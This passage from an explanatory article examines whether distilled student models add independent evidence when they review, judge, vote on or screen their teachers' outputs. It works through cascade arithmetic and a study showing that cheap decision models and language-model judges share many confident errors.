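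Combining related models can still raise accuracy when their errors are partly due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues combined three separately trained runs of one jet classifier, L-GATr-slim, and matched a stronger pretrained model on a standard measure of accuracy. But those runs learned from the true labels, not from each other. The distilled students repeated more of their teachers' false positives than the control students did, so an equally accurate control student would probably add more to an average.

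*JetCoRD* (2026) uses a student differently, to correct the teacher's output. The student receives the teacher's scores and its internal summary of each jet, and the system combines the scores of both models. Because the student trains on true labels, it can learn where the teacher tends to be wrong. But it doesn't receive the original particle data, so it can't recover information that the teacher's summary has lost. Such a student may improve the final answer, but its agreement with the teacher is not independent evidence that the teacher is right.

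### The first-stage screen

A cascade can be more accurate than its fallback, the model or person that receives the doubtful cases, only where the cheap first model keeps a case that the fallback would have got wrong:

$$\text{gain}=P(\text{kept, only first model right})-P(\text{kept, only fallback right})$$

Suppose a student screens 1,000 yes-or-no questions, answers 700 itself and passes the 300 it finds doubtful to its teacher. Alone, the teacher would get 100 of the 1,000 wrong and the student 130, including 70 that both get wrong. The 700 questions the student keeps include 12 that only it gets right and 7 that only the teacher would get right, so the two together make 95 errors, five fewer than the teacher alone. This saves a lot of money but corrects few errors. The 70 questions that both models get wrong stay wrong whichever model answers them.

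*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests cascades that start with a decision model, a cheap classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. It compares two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same 5,003 cases from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

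The decision models were good substitutes for language-model judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But the two kinds of judge made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings and checked whether the language models gave the same wrong answer.

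| First model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

As a result, passing cases up to the next model hardly raised accuracy. Even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the correct answers, no cascade with a low-priced fallback beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. More expensive models from the same companies repeated most of the same errors. In most of the sets, though, the cascades matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost.

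The first model's confidence did not solve the problem. Both decision models were generally less confident when they were wrong, as a cascade requires. But language models repeated Jev's errors most often when Jev was most confident, and a cascade does not pass those cases to the second model.

Some of these errors may be reasonable judgements. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on cases with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the models agree with each other against the human labels, but it is weaker evidence that the models are wrong.

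The results don't isolate the effect of distillation either. The Decider's released training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the fallback judges, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell how many of those labels the Decider learned from. Jev's training data are secret. Still, the results show that a model with a very different design can share errors with its fallback, so a student that learned from its fallback deserves at least as much suspicion.

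If the aim is to catch the teacher's errors, the cases that the student passes on should go to a person or an unrelated model. This fallback can correct only those cases, so someone should also regularly check a random sample of the ones the student keeps.

### Evidence and warning signs by role

| Role | Evidence | Sign that the arrangement is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of its teacher | Song found no advantage from a lightweight outside reviewer; Jin and colleagues found that models readily accept their own errors | It catches planted errors but misses most of the teacher's real ones |
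| Judge of its teacher | Li, Sun and colleagues found that teachers favour their students; the reverse is an inference | Its preference for the teacher shrinks when someone rewrites the answers in a neutral style |
| Verifier of other models | Kang and colleagues found small gains in completed tasks | Agreement with the teacher rises but task success does not |
| Voter | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges were worth about two votes | Unanimous answers are often wrong, or removing the student does not lower accuracy |
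| First-stage screen | Rao and Callison-Burch found large savings but little gain in accuracy | The fallback repeats the errors found in a random sample of kept cases |
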